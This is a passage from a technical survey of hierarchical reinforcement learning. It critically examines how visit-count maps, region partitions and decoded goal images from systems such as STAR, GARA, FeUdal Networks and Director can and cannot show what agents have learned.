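Dividing target counts by area also causes problems. STAR's regions are boxes that divide up the whole square, including the walls, which take up 128 of its 576 units of area. A box that is half wall gets half the count per unit area that it should unless the researcher divides by the open floor alone. In the maze with the camera, a region also spans a range in each of three orientation angles, so its volume mixes distances with angles. Dividing by area treats each selection as spread evenly over the floor, although the Commander selected the region as a whole. Density is easier to interpret for occupancy, where it is the time spent per unit of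 floor.

### Putting two checkpoints on the same grid

Subtracting one checkpoint's map from another's when their partitions differ requires putting both maps on the same set of cells. These cells can be a fixed grid or the *common refinement*, which consists of all the non-empty overlaps between a region of the first partition and a region of the second. STAR never merges regions, so the common refinement of two checkpoints from one run is the later partition. Separate runs produce borders that cross, so their common refinement can have many more pieces than either partition.

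Occupancy counts transfer exactly, because the log contains the robot's positions and the researcher can sort them into any cells. Target counts don't. A decision that targeted a large region has no finer location, so the usual method is to share it out by area:

$$\hat N(C)=\sum_G N_{\text{target}}(G)\,\frac{\text{area}(G\cap C)}{\text{area}(G)}.$$

In the example above, this formula gives each half 20 of the original 40 decisions. The later checkpoint has 30 and 10, so the comparison shows a shift of ten decisions even though the robot's behaviour never changed. Summing the later counts over the earlier region gives 40 decisions at both checkpoints, so no shift appears. Comparing target counts on the coarser partition is therefore safer when one partition refines the other, though it hides any real change of aim inside a region. If the partitions cross, there may be no useful coarser version,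 and the researcher has to assume even spread or log something more precise, such as the states that the Tutor selects.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem in *Strict Subgoal Execution* by using one grid throughout training. They show a four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze after 10,000, 150,000 and 500,000 steps, and each cell covers the same area of floor in all three pictures. Their algorithm also uses its counts to direct the robot. One exploration rule sends the robot to the least-visited cell, and the route planner avoids cells where a large share of attempts have failed. Some cells therefore gain visits because they had few before, so high counts there are weak evidence that the cells are useful for the task.

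The size of the cells is a compromise, because small cells leave most of the grid empty. Five STAR episodes of 17 decisions each give 85 decisions. If each decision falls in one cell, a grid of 448 one-unit cells over the open floor of the Ant Maze would have at least 363 empty cells. The problem gets worse with more dimensions. Yang and colleagues use 50 bins per dimension, which makes 2,500 cells in two dimensions but about 39 trillion in the eight dimensions of one lunar-landing task. For that task they instead estimated entropy from the distances between neighbouring points.

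They report each method's *coverage* (the share of cells the agent visited at least once) and normalised entropy. Every method reached full coverage in the grid worlds, and only the entropy showed that some had concentrated their visits in small areas. But entropy can mislead too. *Scalable Online Exploration via Coverability* (2024) compares a new exploration method with an older one designed to maximise entropy. The new method found twice as many distinct states, yet the older one had higher entropy, and the paper concludes that entropy may not be the best proxy for exploration.

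An agent can visit more cells than another and still have lower entropy. An agent that spreads its visits evenly over 100 cells has an entropy of 6.6 bits. One that visits 200 cells but spends 90% of its time evenly in 20 of them and the rest evenly in the other 180 has an entropy of only 5.1 bits. In a pendulum swing-up task, Yang and colleagues saw entropy fall as their agent explored, because it had to pass through the same low positions repeatedly to build up momentum.

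Both figures were also designed for exploration, where the aim is wide and even coverage. A trained high-level controller with one exit to reach can reasonably target only a few regions, so low entropy in its target counts isn't a defect.

### What occupancy counts pick up besides the policy

Occupancy counts measure time, so a region gets a higher count when the robot moves through it slowly. At 0.1 units per step, a robot crosses an 8-unit block in 80 steps. If it turns a corner at half that speed, the corner block gets 160 steps, and if it gets stuck there, the count may reach several hundred. Counting separate *entries* into a region removes most of this effect. Dividing steps by entries gives the average stay, and a long average stay is a sign that the robot may be stuck.

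The counts also depend on whether the episode ends when the robot reaches the exit. If the robot arrives at step 300 and the episode runs to step 500, the last 200 steps all add to the occupancy of the regions near the exit. Target counts are affected too, because the Commander makes 7 of its 17 decisions after the robot arrives. Stopping the episode on arrival removes these steps and decisions, which can change the map a good deal.

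Every episode also adds to the count of the starting region, whatever the policy does. Yang and colleagues account for this when they read their own heatmaps. In one of their grid worlds, the agent starts in one of three isolated rooms, two of which are used more often than the third, so the occupancy counts are skewed toward those two.

Theoretical work often uses a discounted form of occupancy, called the *successor representation*, in which the starting state appears explicitly. Klissarov and colleagues define it as

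$$\Psi_\pi(s,s')=\mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf 1[S_t=s']\;\Big|\;S_0=s\Bigr],$$

the expected discounted number of times that an agent following policy π visits s′ after starting from s. With a discount factor of 0.99, a visit at step 300 counts for only about 0.05 of a visit at the start. A map of this quantity would make the exit of a long maze look almost deserted, so the caption of an occupancy map should mention any discounting.

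The shape of the maze also affects the counts. An agent must pass through the bend to get from one arm of a U to the other, with or without subgoals. Some layouts trap the agent. In another of the grid worlds, one room has cells where only one direction of movement works and every other action leaves the agent in place. A high count there may reflect many failed attempts to leave.

### Visit counts as a source of subgoals

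Long before anyone drew maps of learned goal regions, researchers used visit counts to decide what the subgoals should be. The idea was that a state which successful trajectories often pass through, such as a doorway between two rooms, is probably worth learning to reach. McGovern and Barto (2001) looked for states that were common on successful trajectories and rare on unsuccessful ones. Klissarov and colleagues describe their score, called diverse density, which for m successful and n unsuccessful trajectories is

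$$\mathrm{DD}(s)=f_1(s)\cdots f_m(s)\,\bigl(1-g_1(s)\bigr)\cdots\bigl(1-g_n(s)\bigr).$$

Here f_i(s) is the fraction of steps in the i-th successful trajectory that the agent spends in s, and g_j(s) is the same fraction for the j-th unsuccessful trajectory.

Because the score uses shares of steps, it depends heavily on how long the agent spends in a state. With two successful and two unsuccessful trajectories of 20 steps each, a doorway that the agent crosses once on each success and never on a failure scores 0.05² = 0.0025. The starting state appears once in all four trajectories and scores almost as much, 0.05² × 0.95² ≈ 0.0023. A spot where the agent spends three steps in every trajectory scores 0.15² × 0.85² ≈ 0.016, more than six times the doorway's score. A practical version would need to exclude such states or count only the first visit.

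The method also requires someone to sort the trajectories into successes and failures. Stolle and Precup (2002) removed this requirement by looking for states that the agent visits repeatedly while solving many different tasks in the same environment. The result then depends less on any single start or exit, but it still depends on the environment's geometry. In an empty square room, trips between random pairs of points cross the middle more often than the corners, although the middle isn't a bottleneck.

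Later methods analysed the graph of possible moves. Q-Cut looks for the weakest set of connections whose removal would separate a start from a goal. *Betweenness* scores a state by how often it lies on the shortest paths between other states. Lingering in a state doesn't affect its betweenness, because the paths come from the graph rather than the agent's movements. Most of these methods need an explicit graph of discrete states, and Klissarov and colleagues note that they struggle in large continuous spaces. They add that, with some exceptions, researchers don't understand well how targeting bottlenecks helps an agent earn more reward.

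A visit map can be circular evidence for a subgoal. If an algorithm chose a doorway as a subgoal because trajectories pass through it, frequent visits there on a later map are not independent evidence that the choice was good. This is less of a problem for GARA and STAR, because visits determine only some of the borders of their regions.

### What to compare a map with

The most useful baseline for target counts is probably a random high-level controller, which selects regions uniformly from the same partition while the trained lower levels run unchanged. Even this controller can appear to favor one part of the maze. Suppose six of the Ant Maze's seven open blocks are left whole and the seventh, at a corner, is cut into eight regions. A random controller selects each of the 14 regions equally often, so 57% of its decisions go to that corner. Per unit area, each small region there gets eight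 times as many decisions as a whole block.

A dark corner on a density map may therefore show only that the algorithm made many cuts there. On a map of raw target counts, every region has the same colour under the random controller, so departures from it are easier to see. The researcher can multiply each region's share of decisions by the number of regions, so that 1 means "as often as chance". A stricter baseline uses STAR's own exploration rule and selects at random only among regions that the analysis has found reachable. If the trained Commander's map looks much like the map for this baseline, the reward has had little visible influence on its choices.

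An agent that is untrained at every level is a better baseline for occupancy. Its map shows how much of the pattern comes from the starting position and the robot's physics. Such baselines can score surprisingly well. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, random exploration covered 0.40 of the space, averaged over training and across most of the environments, compared with 0.86 for their method. Its normalised entropy was 0.71, compared with 0.89 for their method. Without the baseline, a reader might mistake an entropy of 0.71 for fairly even exploration.

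The last comparison is with an agent that has no hierarchy but has learned to reach the same exit. It has no targets, but the researcher can still use the hierarchical agent's partition to count its region visits and transitions. If it crosses the same regions in the same order, the hierarchical agent's occupancy map mainly reflects the route through the maze. The target counts could still be informative, because two agents that follow the same route may choose targets at different distances, or one may have no targets.

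### More episodes or more training runs

The 85 decisions from five STAR episodes aren't independent, because each decision depends on where the previous one left the robot. If they were independent, a region with a true share of 20% would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Resampling whole episodes gives a more reliable interval, though a rough one with only five episodes. If the starting state is fixed and the controller and simulator are deterministic, the five episodes are identical and the extra four add no information.

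Running more episodes makes the map of that checkpoint more accurate. It doesn't show what the algorithm would produce from another random seed. A new seed changes the initial networks and the early exploration, which can move the first border and all the splits that follow. If σ_r is the standard deviation of a region's share between training runs and σ_e the standard deviation between episodes within a run, then the standard error of the average over R runs with E episodes each is

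$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_r^2}{R}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{RE}}.$$

Suppose the standard deviation between runs and the standard deviation between episodes within a run are both 0.10. The standard error is then 0.110 for one run with five episodes, 0.100 for one run with a thousand episodes, and 0.035 for ten runs with five episodes each. A claim that STAR tends to target corners therefore needs several runs, although enough episodes from one run can support a claim about that trained agent. Because each run has its own partition, the researcher has to put the maps on a common grid before combining them, or compute one number per run, such as the share of decisions aimed at the bend.

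The choice of summary statistic can matter even with many seeds. Yang and colleagues trained each method with 20 seeds in each environment. Averaged over the middle half of all runs, coverage was 0.787 for AdaGoal and 0.742 for DISCOVER, and the intervals around these averages don't overlap. But the probability that an AdaGoal run beat a DISCOVER run in the same environment was only 0.51, so AdaGoal's higher average doesn't mean that it usually does better.

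Unlike these figures, their heatmaps come from the first seed alone. This is common, since a picture of one run is easy to read and an average over 20 may blur. Zadem similarly averages STAR's learning curves over ten training runs, while each visit map averages five evaluations of a single policy.

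## What published maps of mazes show

Zadem and colleagues drew the regions that GARA learned in a U-shaped maze at three points in training. For STAR, Zadem also coloured each region by how often the agent visited it. In both series, the regions come to fit the layout of the maze. Some of these patterns could appear even if the agent has not worked out which places matter, because of the rules that determine which regions the algorithms cut.

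### GARA's regions in the U-shaped maze

The GARA pictures come from one randomly selected run out of 20. In the first picture, which Zadem and colleagues date to step 1,000, the left half of the maze is a single region produced by the clustering step. An episode lasts up to 200 steps, so the region's border is based on roughly five episodes. The low-level controller was still choosing at least 60% of its actions at random, so the border mostly reflects how far the agent had happened to wander.

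In the second picture, GARA has split the left half by vertical position (y) and horizontal velocity (v_x). One piece is the top-left corner with the agent moving right, which Zadem and colleagues consider a good starting point for reaching the right half. In the last picture, GARA has also split the right half, which lets the agent aim for the part with the exit.

The caption dates the maps to 1,000 steps, 10,000 steps and the end of training, but the text dates them to 0, 1,000 and 30,000 steps. The caption's dates are more plausible, since the partition was still one region at step 0.

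Only the top-left region has a border in velocity. Zadem and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the manoeuvre, because fewer states lead to the right half, namely those in which the agent is already moving right. The equations of motion make this plausible. Each action changes the agent's acceleration by 0.1, its speed in each direction can't exceed 1, and GARA looks five steps ahead. If the acceleration starts at zero and the position changes by the velocity at every step, an agent moving right at 0.5 that keeps accelerating to the right covers 0.6 + 0.8 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4.4 units. An agent that starts in the same spot but is moving left at 0.5 has to turn around first, and it finishes only 1 unit to the right.

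But the same arithmetic applies everywhere in the maze, so it doesn't explain why GARA used velocity only in that corner. There is a further reason for doubt in another experiment, where Zadem and colleagues swapped the start and the exit and gave a new agent the finished partition. GARA made no more cuts because, they say, the partition already satisfied the reachability property. But this agent had to travel from the right arm to the left. If the turn needs a border in velocity, one would expect a matching border at the top right. Perhaps the smaller regions on the right made it unnecessary, or perhaps the original velocity border was partly due to chance in that run.

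The swap is better evidence for the partition than the pictures are. The agent given the partition began to learn sooner than one starting from scratch, although the two were comparable in the end. In a maze with four rooms, GARA started from the U-maze partition, cut the left side further to fit the smaller openings, and later cut the right side to fit the new walls. The agent again did better with the old partition than without it.

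In an N-shaped maze, GARA with the transferred partition learned faster and ended with a better policy than an agent whose regions the researchers had drawn by hand. Zadem and colleagues describe the hand-drawn regions as intuitive but too coarse for what the low-level controller could do, especially in the middle section. A partition that makes sense to a person can therefore be a poor set of targets for the agent.

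### STAR's maps at one, two and three million steps

In the Ant Maze, the robot starts at the bottom left, goes right, turns up through a passage and comes back left to an exit above its starting point. Zadem maps the regions after 1, 2 and 3 million training steps. Nguyen, a co-author, says the most visited areas shift from the regions before the wall to the corner past it, and finally to the goal region.

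Zadem also observes that regions in difficult parts of the maze, such as the tight corners, have higher counts, and that STAR splits them later in training. Zadem reports that by 3 million steps, the Commander's path stays close to the obstacles and resembles an optimal route. Zadem concludes that STAR learns a more precise partition at bottlenecks, where only a few states lead to the next region.

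In Ant Fall, the robot has to push a block into a chasm and walk across it. At 1 million steps the robot is learning to approach the block, and around 2 million it starts to get across. By 3 million steps, STAR has separated off a "bridge-like" region immediately behind the block, which Zadem reports is the region the Commander targets most often. STAR has also split regions above the chasm by height. Zadem says this supports the hypothesis that the reachability analysis can identify areas of interest and direct the robot's learning towards them. In the slides for *Goal Abstraction via Reachability Analysis in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Zadem makes a stronger claim, concluding that in both tasks STAR "decomposes the task intuitively and focuses its learning on bottleneck areas".

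A path that stays close to the obstacles is probably the clearest sign of competence in these maps. The route through the middle of the corridors is 48 units long. The shortest route for a single point runs from (0, 0) to (12, 4), up to (12, 12) and across to (0, 16), and is about 33 units long, or 31% shorter. A real robot needs some clearance, but a good route should still run close to the inner wall.

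The robot could also reach that wall without planning a short cut, because the Tutor steers towards the centre of the selected region. If the Commander selects a region centred on the passage, at (16, 8), a robot that heads straight there from the start hits the inner wall after 8 units of corridor and has to follow it. A reader can't distinguish this from a planned short cut on a map coloured by region. An agent without subgoals that had learned to reach the exit quickly would also have reason to cut the corners.

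### What the colours count

Zadem describes the same maps in several ways, which imply different counts. The paper's caption refers to the frequency of goals "visited by the Commander". The Commander doesn't move, so this most naturally means the regions it selected, a target count. The readme for the published program, cosynus-lix's *STAR*, fits this interpretation, since it describes the Commander as selecting "an abstract goal to visit". In the discussion of Ant Fall, Zadem writes that the Commander "targets" the bridge-like region, which is also a target count. However, the slides caption the maps "explored abstract states during evaluation", which suggests an occupancy count of the regions the robot entered.

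The paper's account of refinement refers to the goals "visited" in the last episode, which is ambiguous in the same way. A target count seems the more likely meaning, but only the code that drew the maps could confirm it.

The choice matters most for the bridge-like region. If its colour is an occupancy count, the robot spent a lot of time there, perhaps because the crossing was slow. If it is a target count, the Commander often chose that region, but the robot may have needed several attempts to get there. Suppose the robot reaches each of eight regions on the first attempt and needs five attempts for a ninth region at a corner. The corner then receives 5 of the 13 decisions, or 38%, although the robot only needed to reach it once, like the others. Higher counts at tight corners could therefore mean either that the Commander concentrates on them or that the robot often fails to reach them.

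### How much data is behind each map

Each map is based on five evaluations, which contain at most 85 decisions in total. An occupancy count could include up to 2,500 steps, but consecutive steps are almost always in the same region.

These decisions are spread over a fair number of regions. *Can LLMs Translate Human Instructions into a Reinforcement Learning Agent's Internal Emergent Symbolic Representation?* (Ma, Nguyen and Xu, 2025) lists the regions of a final STAR partition for each task, 23 in the Ant Maze and 25 in Ant Fall. If Zadem's partitions were about as fine, a region received between three and four decisions on average. One extra decision changes a region's share by 1.2 percentage points, so regions with three and five decisions would look clearly different on the map although only two decisions separate them. Large patterns, such as the shift from the first arm to the second,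 are more reliable than the ranking of individual regions.

Zadem doesn't state how many trained agents each map is based on. The caption mentions "a policy", which suggests one, but it isn't clear how Zadem chose the run or whether all three maps come from the same one. The choice of run matters because STAR doesn't always improve steadily. In another 2025 paper, *Leveraging LLM with Active Imitation Learning of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning using Emergent Symbolic Representation*, Ma, Nguyen and Xu trained STAR on the Ant Maze for 5 million steps with six random seeds. The average success rate dropped considerably by the end because some runs collapsed. Maps from a run that kept working would show the progression Zadem describes, while maps from a collapsed run might show the robot stuck in the first arm again at the last checkpoint.

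### Why STAR splits the regions the robot visits

Zadem observes that STAR later splits the regions with high counts. Much of this link is built into the algorithm. STAR splits only the start region of a pair from the last episode, so it can't split a region that the robot never enters, however mixed its states are. The observation is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem that the agent pays attention to difficult places.

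A single visit isn't enough for STAR to split a region either, because it trains its forward model on a pair only after collecting a minimum amount of data for that pair. Zadem sets this minimum at 5,000 Commander steps in the Ant Maze and 10,000 in Ant Fall. If a Commander step is one decision, 3 million training steps contain about 100,000 of them, so at most 20 pairs in the Ant Maze and 10 in Ant Fall could reach the minimum by the time of the last map. (One check can cut a region into several pieces, so this is compatible with 23 or 25 regions.) The split regions will therefore nearly always be ones the robot has used a lot.

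The link is strongest if the maps show occupancy. It is less direct if they show target counts, because STAR splits a region only after the robot has reached it and then aimed for another one.

The Ant Maze partition reported by Ma and colleagues has 23 regions. Sixteen are in the lower part of the maze, which consists of the first arm and the corner at its end. The other seven cover the passage and the whole second arm, which together make up the larger part of the floor. Most of the small regions are along the straight stretch after the start. One large region covers much of the first corner, and another covers most of the second corner and part of the passage. The partition is therefore fairly coarse at the passage, which is the maze's clearest bottleneck because all routes to the exit go through it.

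This fits the refinement rule well, though it doesn't refute Zadem's description, since the partition may come from a different run. The robot starts every episode in the first arm, so STAR gets data there in every episode, but it gets data on the second arm only once the robot has learned to go round the corner. The corridor is 8 units wide throughout the Ant Maze, so its "tight corners" are turns, not narrow openings. Even on a straight stretch, STAR may need to cut a region just because its far end is too distant from the target.

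However, visits can't be the whole explanation. In the same partition, the region around the starting point is one of the larger ones, even though the robot occupies it in every episode. Before splitting a region, STAR also has to find that some of its states lead to the target and others don't, and the states near the start may all behave alike. A fairer test of Zadem's claim would compare regions with similar numbers of visits to see whether STAR split the ones at corners more often.

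A different refinement rule can produce almost the opposite pattern. The algorithm in *Performance-Driven Environment Abstraction with Multi-Timescale Learning* (2026) divides mazes into squares and splits a square into four where it needs more detail. Refinement begins near the goal and moves outwards as information about value spreads through the maze. An early map would have its smallest squares around the goal, and a reader could easily assume that area is the hardest part of the maze.

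### What the Commander inherits after a split

A split also affects the counts on later maps. Suppose STAR cuts region G into G₁ and G₂. For nearly every other region F, the Commander's table then contains

$$Q(F,G_1)=Q(F,G_2)=Q(F,G),$$

where Q(F, G) is the estimated return from targeting G while in F. Both halves start with the value that the Commander had learned for the whole, so at first it has no basis for preferring one of them. If it always breaks ties in favour of the first entry, G₁ gets all the decisions that used to go to G, and a map made at that moment would show a strong preference that the Commander hasn't learned. If it breaks ties at random, the halves get similar counts.

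Experience changes these values slowly. The Commander's learning rate is 0.01 in the Ant Maze, so each new result moves an estimate 1% of the way towards that result. If the results stay the same, it takes 69 attempts from one region to move the estimate halfway to its new level. In Ant Fall, where the rate is 0.005, it takes about 138. The Commander rarely explores late in training, so if a half loses the first tie, it could be a long time before the Commander tries it often enough to estimate its value well. Zadem's maps are a million steps apart, which is probably long enough for the Commander to correct old ties, but STAR can split a region after any episode, including the last one before a map.

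Restricting exploration to reachable regions has a similar effect over larger distances. Reachable regions are often close by, so even a Commander that had learned little from reward would tend to select chains of neighbouring regions, which look like an orderly route. A region that STAR hasn't yet found reachable gets few trials and may stay pale on the map, even if it would be a useful target. The restriction doesn't favour the exit over the start, so it can't explain the progress towards the exit in Zadem's maps. That progress requires learning, though the learning might be mostly in the lower levels.

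### The variables that the researchers chose

The regions look like places because Zadem selected the variables that STAR could divide, based on what each task's dynamics require. In the Ant Maze, these are only x and y, so every region is a rectangle on the floor. STAR chose where to divide them. LESSON, one of the algorithms that Zadem compares with STAR, learns its own goal space without such a selection, and its goals are not given as areas of the floor.

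The selection of variables also limits what a region can represent. In Ant Fall, the variables describe only the robot's position, not the block's position or the state of the pit. The bridge-like region is therefore the same before and after the robot builds the bridge. Height helps indirectly, because a robot that stays high over the pit must be standing on something, and Zadem included it to distinguish a crossing robot from a fallen one. But while the robot is still on the first platform, the Commander receives the same region whether or not the pit is full.

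The robot might push the block without any subgoal that represents a bridge. If the Commander targets a region on the far side of the block and the Tutor is rewarded for getting close to it, moving straight towards the target pushes the block ahead of the robot and into the pit. The map would look the same as if the agent had a bridge subgoal. The label "bridge" suggests that the agent chose the region because the block would make it passable, but the Commander's table has no entry for such a reason.

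When Ma and colleagues asked language models to translate instructions into sequences of STAR's regions, they had to add the missing information. In their list of neighbouring regions for Ant Fall, the five regions beyond the pit have no connection to the other 20. In the prompt, they give the block's position and explain that pushing it into the pit makes a bridge.

They also tested how readability changes as STAR refines its regions, using partitions from four stages of training. Each answer was scored from 0 to 1 by its overlap with a sequence written by experts. For one instruction in the Ant Maze, all four language models scored 1 on the coarsest partition, but their scores on the finest ranged from 0.34 to 0.89. In a further test, 11 people wrote instructions to suit each partition. Instructions written for the finest partition got only moderate scores on it and did much better on the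 coarsest one, where there was little room for error. The language models date from early 2025, and newer ones might do better. The experts' sequences describe regions along a sensible route, but nobody checked whether the Commander would choose those regions, so the scores measure how well a language model can read the map and not whether the map explains what the robot does.

The most informative partition would be the one for Ant Maze Cam. In this maze, a block closes the passage until the robot goes to a particular area and faces a camera, so the crucial subgoal is partly a direction to look in. STAR learned to solve the task, but Zadem considered the five-dimensional partition less feasible to visualise and didn't draw it, so there is no map of how STAR divided up the orientation angles.

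A short table would be enough to check whether STAR has captured the role of the camera, because the camera area is only 4 units wide and 8 units long and every region is a list of five intervals. The table could give the angles of each region that overlaps this area and how often the Commander targets it. If STAR has captured the camera's role, it should have separated orientations that open the passage from those that don't. Even then, the variables don't record whether the passage is already open. A robot that has faced the camera and turned away is in the same region as one that never faced it, although only the first can get through.

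## Pictures of learned goals that are not regions, and what people get from them

Latent goals and options have no borders to draw on a floor plan. To show them to people, researchers have searched for the game frame that best matches a goal, decoded the goal into an image, or recorded what the agent does while the goal is active. Each method also affects what the picture shows, for example through a limited choice of frames or the biases of an image decoder. A picture is therefore most informative when a meaningless subgoal would have produced a visibly different one.

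### Matching a direction to a game frame

*FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent whose goals are directions. Its high-level controller turns each screen into a latent state vector s_t and outputs a goal g_t, a vector of length 1 in the same space. Training turns g_t towards the change in the latent state over the next 10 steps when the return was better than expected, and away from it when the return was worse. The low-level controller receives the game's reward plus an internal reward for moving the latent state in the direction of recent goals.

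The design by Vezhnevets and colleagues gives a goal at least some meaning, as a direction of change that has led to reward. They decided against training the whole network in one piece and letting the low-level controller's errors shape the goals, because the goals would then have been internal variables without any meaning.

They examined the goals in the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player has to get past deadly traps to a key before earning any points. For each time step t, they searched the later frames for the one that lay most nearly in the direction of the goal:

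$$f(t)=\arg\max_{t'>t}\ \cos\bigl(s_{t'}-s_t,\;g_t\bigr).$$

They then counted how often each frame was the best match and plotted the counts as bars. The frames with tall bars were ones they describe as useful waypoints. Two of these waypoints were in roughly the same places as the ladder and the key, which Kulkarni and co-workers had chosen by hand as subgoals in a 2016 system.

The agreement is interesting because nobody gave the agent these subgoals. But the search always returns a frame, however poor the match. Suppose the latent space has two dimensions, the agent is at (0, 0), and the rest of the episode contains three frames, at A = (2, 1), B = (6, 1) and C = (3, 4). For two opposite goals, the cosines are:

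| Goal | A | B | C | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (1, 0) | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.60 | B |
| Left (−1, 0) | −0.89 | −0.99 | −0.60 | C |

The agent never moves left, yet C gets a count for the leftward goal just as B does for the rightward one. The bars don't show how close the matches were. All the candidates also come from the agent's own play, so if the agent picks up the key, the candidates will always include a frame near the key. Running the same search with random directions would show how tall the bars get by chance, but Vezhnevets and colleagues don't describe this comparison in their account of the plot.

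The low-level controller receives a projection of the sum of the most recent goals, which also differs somewhat from the plotted goals. The difference may matter little if the goals change slowly. It is less clear which agent the bars come from. Vezhnevets and colleagues trained 100 agents per method with randomly drawn settings, and their learning curves average the best five.

For *Seaquest*, a submarine game, they used a more demanding method. They recorded the goals the high-level controller produced during play, picked one at random, and fed it to the low-level controller for an entire episode. They then averaged the submarine's image over all the frames to make a heat map of where it went. Different goals kept the submarine in different areas, and one made it swim up for air. The test could have failed, because the maps would have looked alike if the low-level controller had ignored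 its goal. However, an agent without a hierarchy got the best scores in *Seaquest*, so goals can have clearly different effects without making the agent better at the game.

Vezhnevets and colleagues changed one part of the design at a time and compared scores. Agents did much worse when the low-level controller's errors shaped the goals, or when the goals were absolute positions in the latent space. Removing the game's reward from the low-level controller lowered scores less. So the training method meant to give the goals meaning also improved scores, but this doesn't show that waypoints such as the ladder were responsible. A goal that covers a single step is hardly a waypoint, yet shortening the horizon from 10 steps to 1 lowered scores less than the other changes did.

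### Decoding a goal into an image

In *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels*, Hafner, Lee and colleagues (2022) objected that earlier hierarchies of this kind had to give the low-level controller the task reward, which makes the high-level controller's contribution doubtful. They also wrote that FeUdal Networks had shown no clear benefit over a baseline without a hierarchy. That seems harsh, since the best FeUdal Networks agent outperformed the others by a factor of seven in the game *Frostbite*, though it lost to the baseline in several games. In the standard version of Hafner and colleagues' own agent, Director, the low-level controller learns only from reaching its goals.

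Director learns a *world model*, a network that compresses camera images into a state vector of 1,024 numbers and predicts how this vector will change. The network also learns to reconstruct the image from the vector. Every eight steps, the high-level controller selects a goal by making eight choices with eight options each, which together form one of about 16.8 million possible codes. A decoder turns this code into a vector of 1,024 numbers for the low-level controller. The world model's image decoder turns the same vector into a picture for human viewers, which the agent never uses.

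Some of these pictures match what the agent did. In one 3D maze, collecting the reward object triggers an animation and teleports the agent to a random place. The high-level controller chose goals that decode into this animation, and the agent reached it at step 125 of the printed episode. In *Crafter*, a survival game, early goals show an inventory with more wood, a pickaxe and a sword, and the agent then collects the wood and makes the tools. In a maze with a four-legged robot, the goals show a purple wall, then the reward object, then the brown wall behind it. This sequence is easy to follow, partly because Hafner and colleagues gave the walls different colours to help the robot find its way.

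In other tasks, the picture is a poor guide to the behaviour. A simulated humanoid's goals decode into a stretched-out pose with open arms, but its body moves forward in energetic jumps. Hafner and colleagues point out that a still image can't show speed, and that the goal vector may well contain a high forward velocity. This is a reasonable guess. The pictures can't confirm it, but a *probe* might, if a simple classifier were trained to read velocity from the vector.

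The picture can also contain details that don't matter to the agent. In a task where the agent collects balloons, it reached them regardless of the wall textures in the decoded goals. Hafner and colleagues conclude that the low-level controller learns to concentrate on the parts of a goal that it can achieve. Its reward makes this possible to some extent. For a goal g and a state s, the reward is

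$$r=\frac{g\cdot s}{\max\bigl(\lVert g\rVert,\lVert s\rVert\bigr)^2}.$$

For a goal of (3, 0) in two dimensions, the states (2, 0) and (2, 2) both earn 6/9, or about 0.67, so the second number makes no difference. A reward based on straight-line distance would rank (2, 2) lower, because it is 2.24 from the goal and (2, 0) is only 1 away. Hafner and colleagues suspect that distance-based rewards performed much worse in their tests because they lack this freedom. The second number does matter once the state vector is longer than the goal, so (2, 3) earns only 6/13, or about 0.46. An image decoder can't leave part of a picture blank, so it draws a wall texture whether or not the goal depends on one.

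In *Pong*, one goal decodes into a screen with a higher score, and the agent does go on to score. The picture is accurate, but it doesn't explain any particular movement of the paddle, and it would fit any agent that plays well.

A realistic picture is weak evidence that the high-level controller chose sensibly. Training encourages Director to use all its codes about equally often, so even a random code should decode into something like a scene the agent has visited. The order of the goals and their agreement with later frames are better evidence, but both depend on which examples are shown. Hafner and colleagues print goal pictures for eight of the more than 80 tasks on which they trained Director and give no rule for the selection. There are many goals to select from, since a single 3,000-step maze episode contains 375.

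The *Pin Pad* tasks, one of their own benchmarks, would allow a stricter test. The agent has to step on up to six coloured pads in the right order and gets no reward until it has finished. An observer could compare each decoded goal with the next correct pad and count the errors. Counting the errors for goals decoded from random codes would show how many to expect by chance.

### Drawing what a subgoal makes the agent do

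In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Johnson and Weitzenfeld (2025) used *option-critic*, an algorithm that learns each option's policy and stopping rule while also learning when to select it. Each option is identified only by a number, which contains no subgoal to decode, so they define an option's subgoal as the state where the option ends. They drew their simulated robot's path through a maze as a row of dots, with a different colour for each of its four options.

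Some of these pictures show failures. In one, all the dots have the same colour because a single option had taken over the whole task. In others, the colour sometimes changes every dot or two, which makes the options little different from ordinary actions. A change of colour may not mark a place that the agent learned to aim for, because the robot occasionally picked an option at random to explore, and training usually ended before this had stopped completely.

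The number of subgoals also depends heavily on φ, a training penalty that discourages options from stopping. Johnson and Weitzenfeld varied φ in a four-room maze, with five runs per value. The last column below is a rough estimate, calculated by dividing the path length by the average option length.

| Penalty φ | Steps to converge | Average option length | Shortest path | Options per path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
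| 0 | 91,826 | 1.0 | 31.4 | 30 |
| 0.01 | 112,610 | 5.0 | 32.0 | 6 |
| 0.05 | 239,665 | 8.7 | 33.8 | 4 |
| 0.08 | 500,579 | 45.3 | 50.4 | 1 |

The same algorithm in the same maze produces about 30 subgoals or about one, depending on a number the experimenter chooses. (Training stopped at around 500,000 steps, so the runs in the last row probably never converged.) The robot learned fastest with no penalty, when its options lasted one step and there was hardly any hierarchy to examine. In a separate experiment, however, the robot needed about 173,000 steps to converge when Johnson and Weitzenfeld forced options to stop after every step, compared with 118,000 when it learned its own stopping rule.

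Johnson and Weitzenfeld also set subgoals by hand, at the doorways and the exit. A person would find these easier to understand than the learned ones, but with them the robot took about twice as long to converge, and its final path was 43 steps long instead of 32. This may not mean that doorways are poor subgoals, because the hand-set version allowed an option to stop only at the doorways and the exit. They suspect that this reduced exploration, since the robot had few chances to try a different option on the way. GARA's learned regions also did better than hand-drawn ones in one maze.

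*Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning* (Wang, Wang and Pajarinen, 2026) draws subgoals on a graph. Its planner, LMTA, works on problems such as choosing which people in a social network should start spreading a message, or planning a route past profitable stops within a travel budget. The high-level controller selects one of 32 learned vectors as a subgoal and sets how many steps to spend on it. The low-level controller then chooses individual nodes of the graph.

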